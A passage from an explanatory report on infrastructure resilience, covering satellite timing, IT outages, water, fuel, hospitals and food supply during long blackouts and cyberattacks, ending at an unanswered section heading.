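A mast that loses the satellite signal relies on its own oscillator. If the oscillator runs fast or slow by a constant one part in 10 billion, typical of a good quartz oscillator, the mast reaches the 1.5-microsecond limit after 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. A rubidium atomic clock that is ten times as accurate takes about 42 hours. Beyond the limit, interference gradually spoils the service. Some operators also send time over fibre from central atomic clocks, which avoids the problem as long as the fibre network works.

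Power grids use satellite time to compare measurements from distant places. Instruments record where the alternating current is in its cycle, and a timing error of 32 microseconds on a 50 Hz grid shifts that reading by about 0.6 degrees, the full error that the usual standard allows. Without satellite time, operators would find it harder to spot oscillations like the ones before the Iberian blackout, though generators would still stay in step. Stock exchanges need accurate time to put trades in order, and European rules require high-frequency traders to stay within 100 microseconds of the official time. Ordinary card payments work despite much larger timing errors.

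Satellite timing has already failed on a small scale. When the US Air Force retired an old GPS satellite in January 2016, a software fault made 15 others broadcast a time correction wrong by about 13 microseconds. Telecommunications companies received alarms for around 12 hours, and some digital radio broadcasts in Britain broke up, but phone networks mostly kept working on their backup clocks. Europe's Galileo system stopped for almost a week in July 2019, and few people noticed because most receivers could also use GPS. Local jamming is more common than failures like these because the signal is extremely faint when it reaches the ground.

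London Economics, a consultancy, estimated for the British government in 2023 that losing all satellite navigation would cost the country £1.4 billion in one day or £7.6 billion in a week, the latter equivalent to roughly 15 per cent of that week's national output. An earlier study by RTI International for NIST estimated that a GPS failure would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. Both figures come from models and cover navigation as well as timing. Transport and emergency services account for much of the estimated British loss.

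### Failures while the power stays on

Batteries and diesel do not help if the computers themselves stop working, and a second data centre may not help if it runs the same software as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that two data centres each fail 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both will be down together 0.01 per cent of the time. If they also share software that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 0.11 per cent, or 11 times as much. A third data centre with the same software would reduce this only to about 0.1 per cent. An organisation can therefore buy a lot of spare equipment and still be shut down by a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables all the copies at once.

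The clearest example is the faulty update of 19 July 2024 from CrowdStrike, an American security company. Its software runs deep inside Windows to block attacks, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. A new configuration file made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20. It read memory that it should not have, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many were in airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres. The machines crashed again on restarting, often before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike's customers took ten days to bring about 99 per cent of their Windows machines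 back online.

Cloud computing also concentrates risk, because three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) receive roughly 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia tried to update the same internet address records. The slower one overwrote newer records with old ones, which a clean-up process then deleted, so other computers could no longer find a widely used database. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because other Amazon services depended on the database and had built up a backlog. Customers of several British banks lost access to their accounts during the outage.

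### The outages of November 2026

A run of American failures began on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email service stopped for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect made servers freeze under heavy load, which occurred when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

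The system then automatically moved traffic away from the frozen servers, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of all servers were unresponsive (EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026)). If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each would have had five times its usual load. This is the same kind of cascade that trips power lines one after another.

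The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. because its communications network had become unstable at 17 of its 22 en route control centres. The network's ageing equipment could not handle the roughly 1,000 connection attempts arriving every four to five seconds. Aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

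L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse. Before L3Harris gave this explanation, the manufacturer of the router where the flood of data began had said that the device worked as the installer had configured it. CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026) reported that L3Harris needed several hours to find the source. The network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas.

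Workday, which runs payroll and timekeeping for many employers, had an outage on the same day. The fault was in its disaster-recovery system, which is meant to protect customers from outages. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some at banks whose own computers were working normally. A day later, maintenance took an internal network of the National Security Agency offline.

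Officials found no sign of a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hackers or a foreign state behind any of the failures, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to upgrades that had gone wrong (Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*). Several commentators suspected a cover-up. The technical explanations are stronger evidence against a coordinated attack than the official assurances, because Microsoft, L3Harris and JPMorgan each described a different fault. The one confirmed attack that week, on the software company Optimizely, affected fewer than 5 per cent of its customers and had no known connection with the other failures.

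Air traffic and email halted within two days of each other without any attack. Several of the failures involved routine upgrades, but operators can't stop upgrading. The FAA, for example, was replacing its copper lines because they were becoming impossible to maintain.

### Cash and offline payments

In a digital outage, shops can still take cash, write receipts by hand and add up prices on a calculator. In a blackout they also have to manage without lights, refrigeration and electric doors, and staff may not know the prices of goods that carry only a barcode. Cash machines stop at once, except the few that run on a bank's emergency power.

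Petermann and colleagues expected queues at bank counters within two hours. Large banks could keep serving customers and record transactions on paper, but some small ones would have to close, and staff might need police help if crowds formed. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, holds reserves of banknotes at branches around the country. Distributing the notes would be harder than supplying them, because armoured vans need fuel and clear roads.

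The study estimated that people in Germany carried 118 euros in cash on average, enough to buy one person food for at least a week. But some people carry none, and reliance on cards has grown. Cash accounted for 65 per cent of German retail payments in the study's figures, and a Bundesbank survey found that by 2023 people used it for about half of their everyday purchases. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep 70 euros in cash for each adult and 30 for each child, enough for about three days.

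Cards can work offline if banks and shops prepare for it. The chip and the terminal can check each other and approve a purchase up to a set limit without contacting the bank. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. Many banks require online approval because someone has to bear the loss if the account turns out to be empty. Sweden, where people rarely use cash, set a target date of 1 July 2026 for making offline card payments available for food, medicine and fuel during outages of up to seven days. Offline payments work well in a digital outage, but in a blackout the terminal works only until its battery runs out.

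### Repairs without phones

Losing communications slows every other repair. Fuel companies need to know which generators are about to run out, and repair crews need to know where the faults are. In Ontario in 2003, telephone companies had trouble getting fuel for the generators at their exchanges. Phones and fuel deliveries can fail together because companies order diesel by phone and the exchanges' generators run on diesel.

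Planners know little about how these problems would combine in a long outage. According to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), a 2018 report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US government, found a lack of understanding of how sectors depend on one another and how long each could run without electricity.

Even a digital outage can leave repair crews unable to talk to one another. On 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, removed a filter during an upgrade, which let a flood of routing data overwhelm the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, many could not reach the emergency number, and Interac debit payments failed across the country. The engineers needed the same network to reach the equipment remotely, and many needed it for their phones. Some had to get SIM cards from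 rival companies before they could coordinate the repair.

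## Water, fuel and medical care

When phone networks fail, engineers in a water company's control room can no longer see how full distant tanks are. They can send someone to read the gauges, but the van needs fuel and the pumps that refill the tanks need electricity. Hospitals have generators and can keep running longer, as long as diesel and water still arrive.

### From the source to the tap and the sewer

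Germany takes about 70 per cent of its drinking water from the ground, according to *Trinkwassersicherheit in Deutschland* (2026), the German government's reply to questions in parliament. Electric pumps raise groundwater from wells or draw water from rivers and lakes, then push it through a treatment plant. River water usually needs more treatment than groundwater. Operators add iron or aluminium salts, which make fine dirt clump together so that it settles or sticks in a filter, and then kill germs with chlorine, ozone or ultraviolet light. Controllers measure the flow and set the doses. More pumps lift the clean water into a water tower or a tank on a hill, and from there it runs down into the mains.

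| Step | What needs electricity | Chemicals | Without mains power or a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well or river intake | Pumps | None | Stops at once |
| Treatment | Pumps, stirrers, dosing equipment, controllers | Metal salts, disinfectant | Stops at once |
| Tanks and mains | Pumps that fill the tanks, remote gauges | Sometimes extra chlorine | Tanks drain within hours to a day |
| Tall buildings | Booster pumps | None | Upper floors lose water at once |
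| Sewers | Lifting pumps at low points | Few | Sewage backs up and overflows |
| Sewage works | Pumps, air blowers, controllers | Metal salts | Untreated sewage flows into rivers |

Water flows from a raised tank without electricity because its weight creates pressure. Each 10 metres of height adds about 1 bar, and German mains run at 4 to 6 bar, so a tank 50 metres above the street can supply normal pressure. German technical rules call for storing at least 24 hours' supply, but the tanks fill and empty every day, so the actual reserve depends on what time the power fails. Petermann and colleagues concluded that suppliers could cover an outage of less than a day on average.

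A few cities rely less on pumps because their water source lies above them. Leipzig gets some of its water by gravity from the Harz mountains, and Vienna gets most of its water from Alpine springs. Cleveland, Ohio, has to pump its water uphill from Lake Erie. When its pumping stations lost power in the blackout of August 2003, the supply to about 1.5 million people was at risk within hours.

Tall buildings lose water first for the same reason. If the mains are at 4 bar and a usable shower needs about 1 bar, the other 3 bar can lift water 30 metres, or about ten floors. Higher floors rely on booster pumps in the basement, which stop when the power fails. If mains pressure then drops to 2 bar, water reaches only the third or fourth floor.

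Many waterworks have generators, and those in the German study had enough fuel for about five days. Operators said they could run a plant at 30 to 60 per cent of its normal output, perhaps with less treatment, and ask people to boil or disinfect the water. Many households cook with electricity, so they would struggle to boil water in a blackout. American utilities seem to be worse off. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) describes backup for water supply as limited and for sewers as very limited.

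Restarting takes time too. Air and dirt get into empty pipes, so crews have to flush and disinfect them and raise the pressure slowly. In July 2007, an incident at the Krümmel nuclear power station interrupted the supply in Hamburg, and pipes burst when it returned.

### Why sewage becomes a danger within days

Sewers need water to carry waste. German engineers size them for 130 to 150 litres per person a day, so if each person has only 15 litres, the flow drops to about a tenth. Solids then settle, block the pipes and attract rats. People can still flush a toilet with a bucket, but a few bucketfuls won't move the waste along the street sewer. Heavy rain helps where it drains into the same pipes.

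Electric pumps at low points in the sewer network lift sewage into the next pipe, and many have no backup. During the Münsterland blackout of 2005, crews pumped out the collecting tanks and took the sewage by slurry tanker to places where it could flow downhill. This worked for small and medium quantities. A large city would need far more tankers at a time when diesel would be scarce.

Sewage works are better protected and usually have generators that can run the whole plant. Without power they can hold roughly a day's inflow, and after that the sewage goes into the river untreated. The blackout of 2003 lasted just over a day in New York, but the city still released almost 2 billion litres of untreated sewage. The bacteria that break down the waste survive a shutdown of four or five days. After a longer one, operators have to grow a new culture.

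Several of these failures combine to endanger health. People wash their hands less, toilets fill up, and some households fetch water from streams that now contain sewage. Stomach infections such as norovirus appear within a day or two and spread quickly in crowded shelters.

Treatment chemicals usually run out later than fuel because plants keep a stock, but they also come by lorry. In September 2021, a driver shortage disrupted deliveries of iron salts in England, and the regulator temporarily allowed sewage works to discharge less thoroughly treated water. Some plants could depend less on the grid. At the time of the German study, about 1,200 of the country's 10,000 sewage works were making gas from sludge, and most of those used it to generate electricity.

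### Emergency wells

Germany has emergency wells that don't depend on the piped water supply. Petermann and colleagues counted about 5,200 of them, and officials still gave the same figure in 2022. Many have hand pumps, and others need an engine or a generator. According to the BBK, the federal civil protection office, an average well yields 6,000 litres an hour. If it runs for 15 hours a day, it can supply 6,000 people with 15 litres each per day, compared with normal household use of about 120 litres per person.

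If all 5,200 wells worked, they could supply about 31 million people, somewhat more than a third of the population. The wells are mostly in cities, where people have few other sources. The BBK plans for at least 14 days of supply and sets aside a minimum quantity for hospitals, important businesses and livestock. Everyone else has to carry the water home. A family of four would have to carry 60 kilograms a day, using the stairs if the lift is not working.

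Berlin's emergency wells show how much depends on maintenance. Of the city's 901 federal wells, 743 needed no work, 141 needed repairs and 17 needed redrilling, according to figures given to the Abgeordnetenhaus, the city's parliament, after inspections in 2024. On the BBK's assumptions, the 743 sound wells could supply almost 4.5 million people, more than live in Berlin. The city also has hundreds of wells of its own. By June 2026, however, many of the emergency wells did not work and the city lacked the money to repair them, according to ntv's *Viele Notwasserbrunnen in Berlin funktionieren nicht* (2026).

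Local plans are patchy as well. *Kein Wasser, wenig Plan?* (Huth, Grull and Gille, 2026) reports on a survey that asked all 401 German districts and independent cities how they had prepared for disasters. Of the 266 that answered, 203 had drawn up a crisis plan but only 106 had put it into practice. In Switzerland, according to the federal office for national economic supply (BWL), between 39 and 63 per cent of people live in areas where the water supplier has fully implemented an approved plan for severe shortages, so it is unclear whether most of the population is covered.

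### Diesel needs electricity too

Generators need diesel, but every step in delivering it normally uses electricity. Pumps load the road tanker at the depot, though some depots can load tankers by gravity. The driver has to get to work, learn where to go and find a clear road, and the supplier wants an order and some assurance of payment. Most American filling stations have no backup power, according to the National Research Council, so they cannot pump fuel from their underground tanks during an outage. Petermann and colleagues expected private traffic to fall sharply after the first 24 hours, which would clear the roads but also strand nurses and tanker drivers.

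Germany keeps oil reserves equal to about 90 days of net imports, so it would not run out of fuel in a blackout lasting a few weeks. The difficulty is delivering it to thousands of small tanks in the right order. The National Research Council describes one attempt to plan for this in Pennsylvania, where much of the diesel arrives by barge. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and senior state officials could not find out from the state emergency office or the US Army Corps of Engineers whether the river locks had backup power.

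Berlin had critical shortages of emergency power and problems with fuel logistics in January 2026, even though most of the city still had electricity. An expert commission identified both problems, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Berliner Stromausfall* (2026). The city government has since promised a plan for distributing fuel in a disaster, according to its reply to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin.

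### When the tanker has to arrive

Suppose a hospital has a 10,000-litre tank from which it can draw 9,000 litres, and its generators burn 150 litres an hour. These are invented figures, but the consumption is realistic for an average load of about 550 kilowatts. The running time is:

usable fuel ÷ consumption = 9,000 ÷ 150 = 60 hours

If the power fails at 8 a.m. on Monday, the hospital's generators will run out of fuel at 8 p.m. on Wednesday. A careful manager would keep 12 hours of fuel in reserve, so the tanker should arrive by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. If the supplier needs a day's notice, the order must reach it by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, when most phone masts in the area will already have lost power. The first delivery replaces 7,200 litres, and the hospital needs the same amount again on Friday and Sunday.

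Switching off a third of the load would make a full tank last almost 90 hours. This is often the easiest way to gain time, although the hospital may have to give up cooling, laundry or some of its operating theatres. Engines also wear with use, and many diesel generators need an oil change every 250 to 500 running hours, so in a blackout lasting several weeks the hospital needs a mechanic and spare filters as well as fuel.

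Forty hospitals like this one would burn 144,000 litres of diesel a day. Five large road tankers could carry that much, but they would have to make about 20 stops a day, and waterworks, telephone exchanges and care homes would need deliveries too. A hospital could therefore lose power because a tanker came six hours late, even if the city had plenty of diesel.

### A hospital on days one, three and seven

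When the power fails, a hospital's generators start within seconds, and batteries keep ventilators and operating lights running until then. Some generators fail, as several did in American hospitals in 2003. In 2012, flooding from Hurricane Sandy disabled the fuel pumps at NYU Langone, a hospital in New York, and staff evacuated more than 300 patients.

If a hospital's backup power works on day one, doctors postpone routine operations and the wards keep running. But more patients arrive, because most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies close, and dialysis centres and care homes have to move some of their patients, many of them to hospitals. Home oxygen machines also stop. A common 10-litre cylinder holds about 2,000 litres of gas, which lasts almost 17 hours at 2 litres a minute, so patients who need constant oxygen soon come to hospital too. The hospital's own oxygen is safer for now because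 large hospitals store it as a liquid, which turns back into gas by absorbing heat from the air.

By day three, the hospital may need water as urgently as diesel. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and a typical four-hour session uses about 120 litres of purified water, as much as eight people's emergency rations. Most patients need three sessions a week, and missing them lets potassium and fluid build up dangerously. The hospital also needs water to sterilise instruments, clean wards and flush toilets. Some staff can't get to work or have children at home because schools have closed, and those at the hospital have been working long shifts.

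By day seven, medicines are running short. Petermann and colleagues single out insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid. Most insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, so the lack of new deliveries matters more than the loss of refrigeration. People with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin. The oxygen tank may also need refilling, and the plants that make liquid oxygen use a lot of electricity. The hospital can't free many beds, because it can discharge only patients who can look after themselves in a home without heat or running water.

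The German study predicted a disaster by the end of the first week at the latest, with very large numbers of people dying or suffering lasting harm. It concluded that medical care would then be impossible without supplies and specialists from outside. The order of events is convincing because it follows from known stocks and treatment schedules. The timing is less certain, since hospitals can ration and share supplies and lower their standards of care.

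### What hospitals did in Berlin and Puerto Rico

No Berlin hospital had to transfer patients because of a technical failure during the power outage of January 2026, the city's government told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the state parliament. The outage affected six hospitals, three of which take emergencies, and 71 care homes. While the hospitals ran on their own generators, the health department regularly asked them about fuel and other needs, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus. The city provided temporary power to the hospitals within 48 hours and to the care homes within 72.

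The expert commission thought Berlin had been lucky that no large hospital lost power. Staff would have had to move several hundred patients, and the city had neither the vehicles nor a practised procedure for doing so, according to the Walsroder Zeitung. The commission wants Berlin to prepare for an event that affects several districts for ten days.

Less than a week after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, the US Defense Department reported that only 11 of the island's 69 hospitals had power or fuel. Most reopened at least partly over the following weeks, many on generators. Dialysis centres shortened sessions to save fuel and water. The storm wrecked the dialysis unit on the small island of Vieques, so patients had to fly to the main island for treatment. A US Navy hospital ship arrived 13 days after the storm, but most of its 250 beds stayed empty at first because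 doctors on the island had trouble referring patients to it.

In early 2018, Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 Puerto Rican households about the months after the storm. About 14 per cent could not get medicines, and almost 10 per cent could not power breathing equipment they needed. About 9 per cent mentioned closed medical facilities. So for many people with long-term illnesses who were not in hospital when the storm hit, the worst disruption was at home.

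This partly supports the German forecast. Many hospitals were in serious trouble within a week, as expected, but some care continued. Puerto Rico also received fuel, medicines and staff from the mainland, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened without them. In some ways its situation was worse than the German scenario, because wind and flooding had also damaged buildings and roads. For months, mainland hospitals also ran short of the small bags of saline they use to give drugs, because factories in Puerto Rico made many of them.

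### What people can run by hand

In manual operation, people open valves, start pumps and set chemical doses themselves, without the automatic controls. This works well during a digital outage but is much less useful in a blackout, because the motors still need electricity.

Muscles can't replace the pumps, as a rough calculation shows. Supplying a million people with 120 litres each a day means lifting 120,000 tonnes of water. Lifting it 50 metres takes about 16,000 kilowatt-hours, before losses in pumps and pipes. A fit person can deliver about 75 watts for eight hours, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, so the job would take roughly 27,000 people every day. An emergency ration of 15 litres each would still take about 3,400. Hand pumps at wells work because they don't have to lift the water far.

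People can do much more by hand when the power is on. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff switched to manual control without losing the water supply. Staff at a treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, did the same for the whole plant after a cyberattack in September 2024. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and crews restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

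Hospital staff can also write records on paper, count drops in an infusion line and ventilate a patient by squeezing a bag. Nurses at NYU Langone ventilated newborns this way in 2012 while carrying them down the stairs. But each patient needs someone to keep squeezing the bag, so ten patients on ventilators would need at least 30 people a day in eight-hour shifts.

Staffing is the main limit for utilities as well. Suppose a water company monitors 30 unstaffed sites from one control room. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at each site around the clock takes more than four full-time workers per site, or about 130 in all. A company that automated the sites to save labour would not have that many workers. It could manage with fewer by sending crews from site to site, if it had fuel and working radios.

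There is less evidence about skills. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that about a third of water workers will be eligible to retire within ten years, and they include many who ran plants before automation. When ransomware disabled the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro's computers in 2019, retired employees came back to help because they remembered how to work on paper. A short drill can show whether a utility's staff can run it manually, but not whether there are enough of them to do so for two weeks. Huth and colleagues report that almost 40 per cent of German districts fear they won't have enough volunteers for emergencies. Many of those volunteers would be needed to distribute water and fuel.

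## How soon the shops would run out of food

Food shops have much less backup power than hospitals or waterworks. Petermann and colleagues cite a survey of eight large German companies in which about half of the branches had some emergency power. They expect most shop generators to run out of fuel within eight hours. Shops without a generator would turn customers away almost at once. Large amounts of food would remain in warehouses and grain silos, so how soon people went hungry would depend mainly on whether anyone could deliver it.

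### From the factory to the till

Most supermarket food goes through a factory, a central warehouse and at least two lorries before it reaches a shelf. Dairies need electricity to heat and cool milk, and bakeries need it to mix and bake. In the German study, food processing often stops as soon as the power fails. Farmers still have to milk their cows, but the dairies can't take the milk.

Warehouses stack goods on shelves up to 30 metres high and use electric trucks and cranes to fetch them, so staff can reach only part of the stock by hand. Around 40 per cent of the warehouses surveyed could keep at least some operations running on emergency power. The average backup time was about 34 hours, although answers ranged from two hours to an unlimited period. Petermann and colleagues expect warehouses across a blacked-out region to stop work within two days. Once the refrigeration fails, frozen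 food stays cold enough for about 24 hours.

The software that turns till records into orders also produces the lists warehouse staff use to load each lorry. In a digital outage, a shop manager can count the stock and phone in an order. In a blackout the phones fail too, so warehouse staff may not know which shops need the food in the warehouse. Deliveries also require diesel and drivers who can get to work.

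After a few hours, shops without generators could reopen. Staff would light the till area with torches, hand goods over a counter during daylight and sell frozen food cheaply before it thawed. Customers would mostly want food they could eat cold, such as bread, sausage, fruit and tinned goods. Petermann and colleagues expect the shelves to empty within two to five days.

### Where "nine meals from anarchy" comes from

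That forecast resembles a much older slogan, "There are only nine meals between mankind and anarchy", which the American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis wrote in *Cosmopolitan* in March 1906, according to a blog post, *A Writer* (2020). Nine meals is three days of food. Supermarkets didn't exist then, so the number can't have come from their stock records.

The modern version of the claim dates from the British fuel protests of September 2000, when farmers and lorry drivers blockaded fuel depots. In *Nine Meals from Anarchy*, a lecture for the think tank nef, Simms (2008) recounts that supermarkets told ministers at a meeting that their shelves could be bare within three days. Simms gives no source for this and places the meeting in August, before the blockades began. Utne Reader's *Nine Meals Away from Anarchy* credits the phrase to Lord Cameron, then head of the Countryside Agency, a government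 body.

There is better evidence that supermarkets were worried. The head of Sainsbury's warned the prime minister at the time that food would run out in days rather than weeks. The blockade ended after about a week. Some shops had rationed bread and milk, but the country had not run out of food. In 2006 the American Trucking Associations predicted serious shortages in the United States within about three days if lorries stopped. Neither source was neutral, because supermarkets wanted fuel and hauliers wanted recognition.

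Three days is a fair estimate of how long a shop's fresh food would last without deliveries, but a country's food would last longer because there is more in homes, warehouses and silos. The prediction of anarchy has the least support. In his own lecture, Simms quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who described eighteenth-century English food riots as disciplined and having clear objectives. Some rioters seized food and sold it at what they considered a fair price.

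### Days in shops, weeks in warehouses, months in silos

The German figures come from surveys made between 2001 and 2006, when companies were already cutting their stocks. The warehouse figures are based on goods leaving at the normal rate.

| Stock | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Shop shelves in a blackout | 2 to 5 days |
| Warehouse, fresh food | 4 days on average (range 0 to 10) |
| Warehouse, refrigerated food | 5 days (1 to 10) |
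| Warehouse, frozen food | 22 days (10 to 50) |
| Warehouse, other food | 18 days (7.5 to 30) |
| Homes in the Münsterland, 2006 | 3 days or more in half of households |
| World grain stocks | 3 to 4 months of normal use |

Buying habits can change the first figure a lot. If a shop has S days' stock at normal demand, customers buy d times the normal amount and deliveries arrive at r times the normal rate, the shelves last:

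days until empty = S ÷ (d − r)

If shops hold three days' stock and deliveries stop, the food lasts three days at normal demand but only a day and a half if customers buy twice as much. If half the normal deliveries still arrive and demand stays normal, it lasts six days. Persuading people not to stockpile can therefore gain a government as much time as finding a lot of extra lorries.

Food that leaves the shelves quickly usually goes into people's kitchens. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the British Retail Consortium estimated that households had £1 billion more food at home than three weeks earlier. Many shops had bare shelves, although the country had no less food than before. People who could not afford to stock up, or who arrived late, still went without.

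In one representative German survey, about 72 per cent of households kept a reserve of food beyond their everyday needs and about 16 per cent kept none. Only 35 per cent of all households had tins or preserves. The most common items were pasta, sugar, flour and rice, and a family without a camping stove or gas cooker would have trouble using much of this in a blackout. In the Münsterland survey, which was not representative, about a third of households had enough food for two days at most. Petermann and colleagues conclude that a region without outside supplies would probably use up the stocks in its shops and homes by the end of the first week.

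Grain lasts much longer because each harvest has to cover a year. World stocks at the end of a season are usually about 30 per cent of annual use, including animal feed and fuel, and China holds about half of them. Finland keeps roughly nine months' worth of grain for human consumption, and Switzerland requires companies to store three to four months' supply of several staples. Britain kept official stocks of basics such as biscuits and flour until the early 1990s, according to Simms, but has since relied on retailers.

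National stocks can also shrink quickly. Simms reports that in 2008 American wheat stocks were heading for less than 300 million bushels, which the US Department of Agriculture put at 35 days' supply. By mid-2025 they had risen to about 850 million.

### The cyberattacks of 2025

In 2025, cyberattacks interrupted food supplies in the United States and Britain, although warehouses still had power and lorries could still run. United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies more than 30,000 shops and other sites, found intruders in its computers on 5 June. It shut down its whole network the next day, which stopped electronic ordering and invoicing.

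UNFI's staff took orders by hand and sent out what they could, while some shops turned to other wholesalers. Shelves emptied in some branches of the supermarket chain Whole Foods, UNFI's largest customer. The company restored its main ordering systems in about three weeks. It estimated the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million, equal to four to five days of normal sales.

Marks & Spencer, a British retailer of food and clothing, discovered a cyberattack over the Easter weekend in April. The attackers had got in by impersonating an authorised user. The company took parts of its food ordering system offline, and staff tracked fresh food with pen and paper. Managers could no longer match deliveries closely to sales, so shelves had gaps and more food went to waste. Online clothing orders stopped for more than six weeks. Marks & Spencer first estimated that the attack would cut operating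 profit by about £300 million before insurance, but its food sales grew by almost 8 per cent over the half-year.

The Co-op, which has about 2,300 food shops in Britain, disclosed a cyberattack on 30 April and began to restore its ordering system about two weeks later. It lost £206 million in sales in the first half of the year. The shortages mattered most on Scottish islands where the Co-op was the only large shop. The company decided to send its 12 most remote "lifeline" stores three times their normal share of the available stock, and another 20 stores twice their normal share.

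The attacks are good evidence that a large food company can keep operating for weeks at reduced volume, using paper instead of computers. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if several chains were attacked at once, because customers in most towns could walk to another supermarket. In a wider attack, rival shops and wholesalers could not make up the shortfall.

### The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026

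In the early hours of 12 October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets (ABC News, *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*, 2026). They started long defrost cycles and set the target temperature to 50°C. The heat lasted about six hours, and shops had to throw away fresh and frozen food. The attackers also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives, and at least 15 fires broke out (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026).

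Estimates of the losses conflict. The Intermarché chain alone reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in one day, but Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) gives a figure of several million from the French broadcaster BFMTV. Five million euros would be only about 7,000 euros per victim, which seems low for a supermarket's chilled and frozen stock, even if some victims were small.

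A second wave followed on 2 November. Early counts put the number of affected shops at more than 50 in Belgium, a limited number in Sweden and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). The number of affected countries later rose to at least 11. In Ireland, the SuperValu chain cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores as a precaution (Coker, 2026, *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*).

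The controllers accepted ordinary commands, so the attackers needed no malicious software. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) attributes the sabotage to equipment that owners had connected to the internet with default passwords and settings. Many of the controllers were discontinued models for which the manufacturers no longer issued security updates. A Belgian installation company sent out technicians from 1 a.m. and found about 20 affected units among the hundreds it managed. The affected units needed physical modifications as well as new software. At three sites of France's national blood service, separate temperature monitoring raised the alarm before anything spoiled.

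France has accused Iran of the October attack. A government report published on 9 November attributes it to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that American agencies had linked to attacks on water utilities. Investigators cited Farsi text, internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, and tools the unit had used to scout other industrial equipment. DomainTools Investigations points out that nobody has independently verified this evidence. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility, but their video contained only details already public, and Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state.

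The French report does not cover the November wave, and the attackers remain unknown. Belgium's cybersecurity agency said on the day that it did not know whether they had used AI. Even without AI, they could have used a default password to change a temperature setting.

These attacks destroyed food but did not cause a general shortage. The first wave missed about 93 per cent of French supermarkets, and even in the shops it hit, tins, pasta and flour were safe. An attack on central cold stores could do more damage, because they hold weeks of frozen food for many shops.

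### Feeding a million people on grain

If shops could no longer offer a normal range, a government could hand out a plain ration. Humanitarian agencies plan on 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, and a tonne of grain contains about 3.5 million. A city of a million people would therefore need:

1,000,000 × 2,100 ÷ 3,500,000 = 600 tonnes a day

A large articulated lorry carries about 24 tonnes, so this comes to 25 loads. If each lorry made a 400-kilometre round trip and burned 35 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres, the fleet would use 3,500 litres a day, slightly less than the 3,600 litres that one hospital burned in the earlier example. Even a severe diesel shortage would probably leave enough to move basic food, if officials gave food deliveries priority.

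Handing out the grain would take more organisation. Petermann and colleagues suggest equipping one shop per 10,000 inhabitants for disasters. The city would then have 100 such shops, each receiving 6 tonnes a day. If families of four collected a week's ration at a time, each shop would serve about 360 families a day, and each family would carry home about 17 kilograms.

The grain would also need processing before people could eat it. Milling a tonne of wheat takes roughly 80 kilowatt-hours, so the city's mills would need about 2,000 kilowatts continuously, nearly four times the load of the example hospital. Large generators could supply this, but somebody would have to bring them to the mills and keep them fuelled. Households would still need clean water and heat to make porridge or flatbread. Public kitchens, which the German plans include, would save fuel. Grain alone lacks some vitamins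 and is unsuitable for babies.

Germany's government holds about 800,000 tonnes of emergency food, mostly unmilled grain. At 600 grams per person a day, this would feed the whole country for about 16 days. A normal German harvest of around 40 million tonnes would last more than two years at that rate, although farmers feed much of it to livestock. People in German cities could therefore run out of food even if the country still had plenty of grain.

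### Would people starve, and would rationing prevent it?

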